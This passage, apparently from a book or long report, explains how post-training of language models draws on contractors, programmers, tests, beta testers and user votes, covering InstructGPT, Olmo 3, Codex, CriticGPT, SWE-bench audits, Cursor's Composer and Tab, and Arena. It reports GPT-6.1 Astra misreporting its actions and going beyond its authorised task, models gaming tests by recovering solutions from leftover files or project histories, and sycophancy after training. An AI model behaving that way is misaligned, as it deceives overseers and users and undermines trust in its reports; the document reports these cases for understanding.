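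InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equal, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Its training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The researchers had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They found no improvement in social bias.

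InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several unknown factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model probably learned to favour hedging in general. Benchmark scores on some other tasks also fell, which the researchers largely corrected by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

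### Olmo 3, step by step

Models now do much of the work that human contractors did for InstructGPT. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* notes that SFT now often uses answers written by a model, so anyone checking for bias has to examine that model instead of a group of human writers. Readers can trace this change through a whole pipeline in the published data for Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, a post on the blog Interconnects, Olmo team member Nathan Lambert describes its post-training as distilled from leading open and closed models, meaning that Olmo 3 learned from their outputs. The details below are for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering.

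The SFT data for the 32-billion-parameter model contain about 2.25 million examples. People supplied some of the requests, with about 76,000, or 3%, coming from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Far more came from existing collections of maths, science and programming problems, many of them repeated with different answers. Models wrote the answers and the reasoning behind them, chiefly two models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. For one large set of Python problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests, and the team kept the solutions that passed.

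The small share of requests from real users seems to have been valuable. In an experiment on an older model, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added one type of data at a time. Adding requests from WildChat and from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, raised the score on a test of open-ended chat from 19.0 to 38.5, more than any other addition did.

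Such requests also need sorting. WildChat users role-play a lot, and in a draft set of 57,819 chat examples for the later reinforcement learning, the characters Natsuki, Monika and Sayori each appeared more than 1,000 times. The team limited each character to ten appearances. It also removed requests that the model couldn't fulfil, such as those for images, and answers in which a model claimed to come from another developer.

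For the next step, preference tuning, the team used DPO on 200,000 pairs of answers that no rater had compared. About a fifth of the requests came from WildChat. For each request, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote the "preferred" answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the "rejected" one. The method, delta learning, assumes that a much larger model will usually write the better answer. In some pairs the "rejected" answer will be better, but labeling pairs this way takes almost no effort.

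In an experiment on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the contrast between the answers mattered more than the good answers themselves. Before this step, the model averaged 70.3 on a group of ten tests. Fine-tuning it on the large model's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while using DPO to make it favour those same answers over the small model's raised the average to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitating the large model's answers did harm because they were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from. The difference between a strong and a weak answer could still help the model improve.

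The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 problems and requests. Programs scored most of the answers by comparing mathematical results with a known solution, running code against tests, and checking whether an answer obeyed exact constraints in the request. For general conversation, Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. About 7,000 of the chat items were exam questions with answers by subject experts, and about 7,000 more were requests from WildChat.

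The algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight programs pass all their tests and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and the algorithm makes the successful programs more probable and the failures less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing, so the team discarded such groups. When the model never solves a problem, the effect is close to that of a starting probability of zero, because there is no successful answer to reinforce.

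Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so β in the formula above would be 0 and nothing would hold the model near its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice and report that it neither destabilised training nor led the model to over-optimise its rewards. One likely reason is that a program checking a sum stays reliable when the model's style changes, whereas a learned reward model may not. The algorithm also limits the size of each update. But part of the reward still came from a language model acting as judge. Data also mattered. When the team trained a model only on requests with exact constraints, it followed constraints better but became worse at conversation. Mixing in other kinds of problems prevented most of that loss.

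Because the team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after every step, the contribution of each is visible:

| Test (score out of 100) | After SFT | After DPO | After the first reinforcement learning run | After the extended run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Following exact constraints (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
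| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the gain in programming, while reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in following constraints, which it rewarded directly. The chat score rose by 9.5 points with DPO, but reinforcement learning then erased that gain. A language model judges that test too, so the score only indirectly reflects what people would prefer. When the team went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on the smaller model, the average score was 71.9, compared with 74.1 when DPO was included, though each figure comes from a single run.

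People still made many of the decisions. Staff chose the data sources and their proportions, and before settling on a version of the model, they read the candidates' answers to a series of questions, which they call a "vibe test". For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, they sometimes weighed their impressions against the scores. After DPO, they carried two candidates into reinforcement learning, the one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but made a better impression.

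The Instruct version also shows what can go wrong when models compare answers. Besides the pairs from a large and a small model, the team had GPT-4.1 judge answers from a pool of models. At first this didn't help, probably because most of the answers were good and the pairs contained little contrast. It worked once the team always included weak models in the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. GPT-4.1 also tended to favour long answers, and the large Qwen model tended to write them, so both kinds of pairs taught the Instruct model to be wordy. For conversational requests, the team therefore kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

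*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, a side effect that a length limit would not catch. The rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. It was lower when DPO used only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged than when it used only the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. No rater had chosen the answers in the Qwen pairs, although developers often attribute sycophancy to raters who like being agreed with.

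## What do programmers contribute?

Programmers can supply four things that most other raters can't: code with an explanation of how it works, informed comparisons and reviews of a model's code, written corrections, and tests that a program must pass. Training uses each of them differently. Training on an example of good code changes the probability of every token in it. A comparison shows only which of two answers is better. A written correction usually has to be turned into a repaired program before a model can learn from it. A test shows only whether a program passes or fails, but the developer can run it on as many attempts as the budget allows.

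### Code with explanations

The first programmers to contribute on a large scale did so unknowingly, by publishing their projects on the website GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python from the site. Descendants of the resulting model, Codex, went into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model's code has to pass every test for that problem, 7.7 on average. With one attempt per problem, Codex with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of them, while a GPT model of the same size solved none.

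In today's terms, this step was closer to continued pretraining than to fine-tuning, because Codex trained on 100 billion tokens of Python that had passed only a few simple filters. The researchers were surprised that starting from a GPT model sped up training but didn't improve the finished model, possibly because the code dataset was so large.

For the next round of training, OpenAI assembled about 50,000 problems whose answers were complete, self-contained functions, because Python files on GitHub also include configuration settings, scripts and stored data. About 10,000 came from programming contests and interview practice sites. For the other 40,000, the researchers ran the tests of open-source projects, recorded each function's inputs and outputs, and turned those records into new tests. They then used Codex to generate 100 solutions to every problem and discarded the problems it never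 solved, which were probably ambiguous or too hard. Fine-tuning on the rest raised the HumanEval score to 37.7%. The tests only helped to select the examples, and training used the usual prediction loss on the reference solutions.

A model trained to imitate programmers' code can also imitate their mistakes, and training it on more code doesn't solve this problem. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. This gap was larger for larger models.

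OpenAI was soon paying programmers as well. Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40% were programmers, and the rest labelled data. A developer in South America said that he had taken a five-hour unpaid test for the work, in which he had to explain in written English how he would approach a problem before writing the solution. If he found a bug, OpenAI wanted him to describe the fault and the correction instead of simply fixing it.

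He guessed that OpenAI wanted examples of a programmer's reasoning, which public code seldom includes. OpenAI declined to comment, but the guess fits how SFT works. Both the explanation and the code count towards the loss, so the model learns to write out a plan, which it can then use to predict the program. The programmers didn't have to be exceptional for this. According to Semafor, such contractors typically had no computer science degree and wrote basic code.

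Some of OpenAI's purchases go back further. Jonathan Siddharth, the head of the staffing firm Turing, told Semafor that he visited OpenAI in early 2022 to offer it software engineers, but the researchers he met wanted data. They had noticed that adding code to a model's training data improved its reasoning, and they asked him to recruit programmers to complete software tasks for training GPT-4. A former OpenAI employee said Turing played an important part in the large performance improvement that led to ChatGPT. Neither man gave a measurement, and Turing now sells the same service to most of the large AI developers. The Codex experiment is better evidence, because OpenAI tested the model with and without the selected code.

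### Comparisons and reviews

A programmer may need an hour to find a security hole in one of two functions, but the reward model receives only the resulting preference. That preference is wrong whenever the programmer misses the hole. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's reviewers missed such flaws and trained a model to help them.

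The model, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. It received a question and an answer containing code, and commented on specific lines. To train it, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were supposed to check that an earlier critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several reviews of the altered code, including their own explanation. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with a reward model and reinforcement learning, much as it had trained InstructGPT.

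For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same kind of code by hand. They came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. They found far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT did when asked for a review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortness of the human reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and last to the difficulty of the bugs.

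In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name could pass this check. A reviewer who tried the function on one file inside the folder and another in an unrelated folder would have seen it behave correctly both times.

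Inserted bugs are not typical of the mistakes models make, so the team also used code in which an earlier rater had found a real fault. Contractors preferred the model's reviews to human ones in 63% of those cases, compared with more than 80% for inserted bugs. Still, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of code, probably because raters agreed less about which review was better when nobody had told them what was wrong with the program. By a rough extrapolation, a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as the critic did.

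The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer together with the criticism, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without the critic, second raters lowered it that much in only 6% of cases. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the critic had picked out. Even so, they mean that hundreds of faulty answers had entered the training data with top marks.

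CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial ones more often than people did. When contractors started from its review and deleted what they thought was wrong, the result was about as complete as the model's review and contained fewer false claims, though still more than a human review. OpenAI didn't test what matters most for training, whether a coding model trained on the improved ratings would write better code, because the experiment was too expensive. The programs in the study were also short and none spanned several files, while current coding models mostly work on projects that do.

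### Written corrections

A written correction contains more information than a preference because it can identify the fault and suggest a fix. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) found a way to train on such corrections in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. They used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 beginner Python problems with three tests each. The model failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the problems.

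For each of these, a hired annotator picked a wrong program that looked easy to repair, described the fault and how to fix it, and then made the smallest change that passed the tests. The researchers kept 195 of these annotations, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 each on average, or about $4,500 altogether. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 44 of them, so that it learned to repair a program by following written advice. Given the annotators' advice on 128 other problems, this copy found a working repair for 78 of them (61%). The researchers then trained the original model on those 78 repaired programs, but not on the advice itself.

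The researchers tested the result on 100 further problems and compared it with the results of training on other data for the same problems. The columns show pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the problems | 22% | 63% |
| Advice and repairs by an InstructGPT model (better of two versions) | 25% | 59% |
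| Repairs by the annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the model, following the annotators' advice | 36% | 68% |

A difference of three points on 100 problems is too small to show that the model's repairs were better to learn from than the annotators'. The gap between the repairs and the reference solutions is more convincing, though surprising because all of these programs were correct. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues found that more of the reference solutions than of the repairs were very improbable for the model. A repair keeps most of what the model wrote and changes the part that was wrong, so the model can learn from it with a smaller adjustment.

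The InstructGPT model's advice was often useless. In 14% of a sample of 50 comments, the model found nothing to correct and sometimes wrote remarks such as "Great job!", although every program had bugs. The annotators addressed an average of 1.8 bugs per comment, compared with 1.1 for the model. The researchers expected this gap to narrow as models improved. They also found that repairs succeeded less often when the advice covered several bugs, which is a problem because real software usually has more than one.

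### Tests as rewards

One problem in that study asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers without excluding zero and negative numbers. The annotator pointed this out in a comment, and the repaired program removed those numbers before sorting.

Suppose a developer uses the problem for reinforcement learning, with the first three rows below as tests. The first row is the example from the problem, and the other rows are invented.

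| List | Correct answer | Answer from the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 | 37 | 37 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 5, 9, 5 | 18 | 18 |
| −1, 0, 2, 3, 4 (not among the tests) | 9 | 1 |

The wrong program passes all three tests because none of their lists contains zero or a negative number. Suppose the model writes eight programs. Five make this mistake, one is correct and two crash. The six that pass earn a reward of 1 and the two that crash earn 0, so the average is 0.75. With the group method used for Olmo 3, each passing program counts as +0.25 and each crash as −0.75. Training makes both the correct program and the wrong one more probable, but it reinforces the wrong one five times as much because the model wrote it five times.

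Adding the fourth list as a test reverses this. Only one program now passes, so the average drops to 0.125. The correct program counts as +0.875 and the other seven as −0.125 each. By adding one line, the programmer who thought of the negative number determined which program the model learns to write.

Developers call this kind of reward verifiable because software can check it without relying on anyone's opinion. The check covers only what the tests examine, so wrong programs can pass, as here. Tests can also fail correct programs by requiring something the problem never mentioned.

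OpenAI has published two audits that give an idea of how often tests go wrong, though both concern benchmarks rather than training problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the project's code, and its fix has to pass tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Before releasing the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each candidate problem for unfair tests. By early 2026 the best model solved 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

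They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description left out. The first group includes a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. The second group includes a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its tests come from a fix for three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

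The audit covered only problems that a strong model tended to fail, so its percentages don't apply to the whole set. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the full set of 500. This kind of audit is also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review. AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then judged 200 of the problems to be broken, 27.4% of the set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the set after finding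 that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

This audit is one sequel to CriticGPT. Models now help people check whole projects and the tests themselves, but they still tend to miss tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, while the agent review did so in only 4.1%. Of all the faults, this one would do the most to reinforce bad code if it occurred in training.

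The audits don't show how common such faults are in training problems, but developers often build these problems from the same material, existing projects and the tests their programmers wrote. A test so strict that every attempt fails only wastes some computing. A test does more harm if a few attempts happen to match its unstated requirement, because training then reinforces guessing or remembering that requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the description didn't require and linked it to a particular release of the software, so the model was probably recalling the project's documentation.

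Discarding problems that a model never solves, as OpenAI did for Codex, removes many tests that are too strict. It doesn't remove any that are too lenient, so somebody has to find those by reading programs that passed.

### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, now combines these contributions in its Composer models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Cursor trained only for software work. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot confirmed this after press reports, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

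Cursor first continued the pretraining on mostly code, and finished this phase with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile, the team tried three amounts of it on a smaller model from Alibaba, then applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to each version. Versions with lower loss on Cursor's own code later earned higher rewards. Three versions are a small sample, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess.

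Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in copies of the environment its customers work in. The model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. It attempted each task several times, and training reinforced the attempts that earned higher rewards, which were based on the correctness, brevity and quality of the code. Unlike the Olmo 3 team, Cursor kept a KL penalty.

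Tests alone would have produced an unpleasant colleague, so Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The staff watched the model during training and added more rewards when it picked up new habits. At one point, it began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in the comments of the code. Another penalty discourages unnecessary effort:

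penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, including the tokens written and the tools used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty initially grows by 1 per unit of effort, but after 99 units this rate falls to 0.1. The model therefore has a stronger incentive to finish an easy task quickly than to cut a long task short.

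Cursor's main test, CursorBench, comes from its own engineers' coding sessions. Requests are typically short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. This is a large gain, but Cursor wrote the test and ran it in the same software that the model had trained with. On the public multilingual SWE-bench, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi and 73.7% for Composer 2, but Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi, which would leave almost no gain.

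Composer 2.5 has the same base. During reinforcement learning, the model became good enough to solve most of its training problems, which left it little to learn from them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company therefore used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working project with many tests, without breaking the rest. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the project's existing tests determine its reward. Programmers who wrote those tests to protect their own software thus helped train the model. However, the model sometimes recovered what it needed from leftover files instead of working it out.

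The other main addition is a form of written correction. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one small mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities for what to do next. It then uses a KL term to train the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues needed a second model to turn advice into repaired programs, whereas Cursor gets the target probabilities from the same model, with the hint in its context. The correction applies only to the step that went wrong.

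Independent tests put Composer 2.5 close to the leading general models of the time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in The Batch, reports that it scored 63 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each in its own developer's software and at its highest setting. Small differences in these scores mean little, because one of the index's three parts is a version of SWE-Bench Pro. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, so it may soon stop relying on another company's pretraining.

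## What do beta testers and early users contribute?

Beta testers and early users type requests that programmers' tests miss because nobody at the company foresaw them, and they react to the answers while doing their own work. Developers can add these users' ratings, or records of what they did with an answer, to the training data. They can also respond to fault reports by rewriting the raters' guidelines, collecting different data or adjusting a filter. If testing reveals problems, they can delay or cancel a release.

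Only ratings and behaviour that enter the training data change the model's weights directly. If a tester reports that a chatbot refuses to help with chemistry homework, the weights don't change until somebody decides what the model should do instead and produces examples or comparisons to teach it. But the report may change a guideline used in thousands of judgements, whereas one thumbs-down among millions has almost no effect.

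### ChatGPT's beta and research preview

OpenAI began building what became ChatGPT in early 2022, partly because conversation would provide constant feedback for reinforcement learning. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that beta testers did not take to the chatbot as the company had hoped. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said people weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. For a while, OpenAI tried to build chatbots for professionals in particular fields instead, but it lacked the right data to train them. It then released the general chatbot without much confidence that it would succeed.

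Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, remembers the testing more favourably. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), he says the private beta made the team confident that people might enjoy the product. He told The Verge (2024) that, as far as he could recall, about a tenth of the test group used it every day. His colleague Nick Turley emailed every tester daily. Two testers, friends of the team who had founded companies, talked to the model for 12 to 16 hours a day.

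The accounts may describe different rounds of testing, but both could be true of the same round. If a tenth of a group uses something daily, most of the group has not made a habit of it, and a developer can reasonably find either fact more important. All these people were speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded. The beta gave little idea that more than a million people would try the chatbot within five days of its release. Friends of the staff were probably a poor sample of the public.

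The beta influenced which product OpenAI tried to build next, and therefore what data the company needed. None of these accounts describes the beta as a source of training data.

The research preview collected reports more systematically. In its launch post, OpenAI asked users to flag, through the chat window, bad answers, harmless text that the content filter had blocked, and harmful text it had missed. It particularly wanted examples of harm that occurred when nobody was trying to provoke the model. Staff can invent attacks themselves, but they can't easily guess what will go wrong when millions of people ask ordinary questions.

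At that stage, paid trainers rather than users supplied the comparisons for ChatGPT's reward model. Users who flagged answers were therefore reporting problems to OpenAI, and the post doesn't describe their reports as a reward signal. OpenAI credits lessons from releasing GPT-3 and Codex for some of ChatGPT's safety measures, but doesn't trace any measure to a particular report.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

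On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

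Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify the evaluations. Without their names or the scores, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

Jain also described an improvement in the new model, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A beta tester might well have noticed only the persistence, because the job got finished. Someone has to compare a model's report with a record of what it did to discover that it has misreported its actions, and this is easier in a controlled test than during a working day.

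The company ran these tests itself, so the case shows how testing can affect a release rather than what the public contributed. Cancelling the release did not fix the model's faults. OpenAI would have to train the model further to fix them, using the test findings to decide what to train for.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update after giving more weight to users' approval than to its expert testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days for sycophancy. OpenAI then promised to let such doubts block a launch even when users' ratings looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would try a model and comment on it before launch.

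### What users' reactions measure

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company collects when it tests a new model with a small number of users: thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records one person's reaction to one answer. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating doesn't show what. The answer may have been false, or true but unwelcome, or the question may have been impossible to answer. OpenAI has also trained models on these ratings, using them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

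In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers to the same request and picks one, which removes the effect of the request's difficulty. The result has the same form as a rater's comparison, so a developer can train a reward model on it. But the user is usually in the middle of something else and has no duty to check either answer, so a bug that a paid reviewer might find in fifty minutes will seldom affect a choice that takes ten seconds.

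An A/B test compares groups of people rather than answers. The developer randomly assigns users to the old model or the new one and compares the averages. Because assignment is random, a large difference is probably due to the model rather than to the kind of person using it. The developer can compare anything they record, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, messages sent or whether people return the next day. These numbers can be hard to interpret. For example, people may send more messages because they find a chatbot useful, or because its first answer was unclear and they had to ask again.

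Developers use an A/B test to decide which of two finished models to keep. The test itself doesn't train either model, whereas a reward changes a model's weights over many thousands of answers.

### Public votes and private variants

The best-known public voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that developers also use to train reward models. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

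The votes measure which answers visitors prefer for the requests they choose to type. Visitors usually don't need the answer for anything, so they may have little reason to run the code or check the facts. Companies still advertise their rank on the site, which gives them a reason to train their models to rank higher.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model under invented names and then published a score for only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main site between January and March. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

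Publishing only the best score inflates it. Every score combines a model's real strength with an error, because the number of votes is limited. Whoever picks the highest of several scores tends to pick one with a lucky error, so on average

expected value of the highest of *N* scores > expected value of a single score

whenever *N* is at least 2 and the scores vary. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

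Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

How much the practice helps in reality is harder to establish. The paper's simulation results are inconsistent, since a summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By Arena's analysis, a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after the release.

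New votes remove luck but not real differences in how well the versions please the site's visitors, so a developer with 27 versions can still choose the one that pleases them most. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues consider it a distortion because the best model for these voters may not be the best for other purposes. When Meta released Llama 4, the version on the leaderboard differed from the one the public could use, which supports the researchers' concern in at least that case.

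The two sides also argued over who receives the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The researchers separately counted models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret, and estimated their share at 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

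Developers can train models directly on this data. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, but did little for other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. It does suggest that a model can improve on the kind of request these visitors make without improving in general.

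Both parties had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that began the study after noticing that visitors saw its model less often than its competitors' models. Arena needs developers and the public to trust its rankings. It said its testing rules had been public since March 2024, any developer could test several versions if capacity allowed, and Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators had not addressed choosing the best private score in their first replies.

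Under the rules LMArena published in September 2025, a score from votes cast before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several versions, and only they still see the results for unreleased ones. The site also gives these developers its visitors' conversations to help them improve their models, so the visitors are in effect unpaid beta testers.

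### Cursor Tab

Cursor, the maker of the Composer models, trains its models using customers' behaviour as a reward and sends the updated model back to them within hours. It did this first with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company learns a great deal about which suggestions people want without asking for ratings.

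Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what they will do next. Cursor therefore wanted to show a suggestion only if it had a reasonable chance of being accepted. GitHub Copilot had apparently handled this with a separate filter. In 2022, an outside programmer found that the filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid making suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

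To illustrate the rule, Jain gives an accepted suggestion a reward of +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The same method works for any threshold *t*. With a reward of 1 − *t* for acceptance and −*t* for rejection, the average is *p* − *t*. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

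Training follows a rule called the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ average of (reward × ∇ ln π(suggestion))

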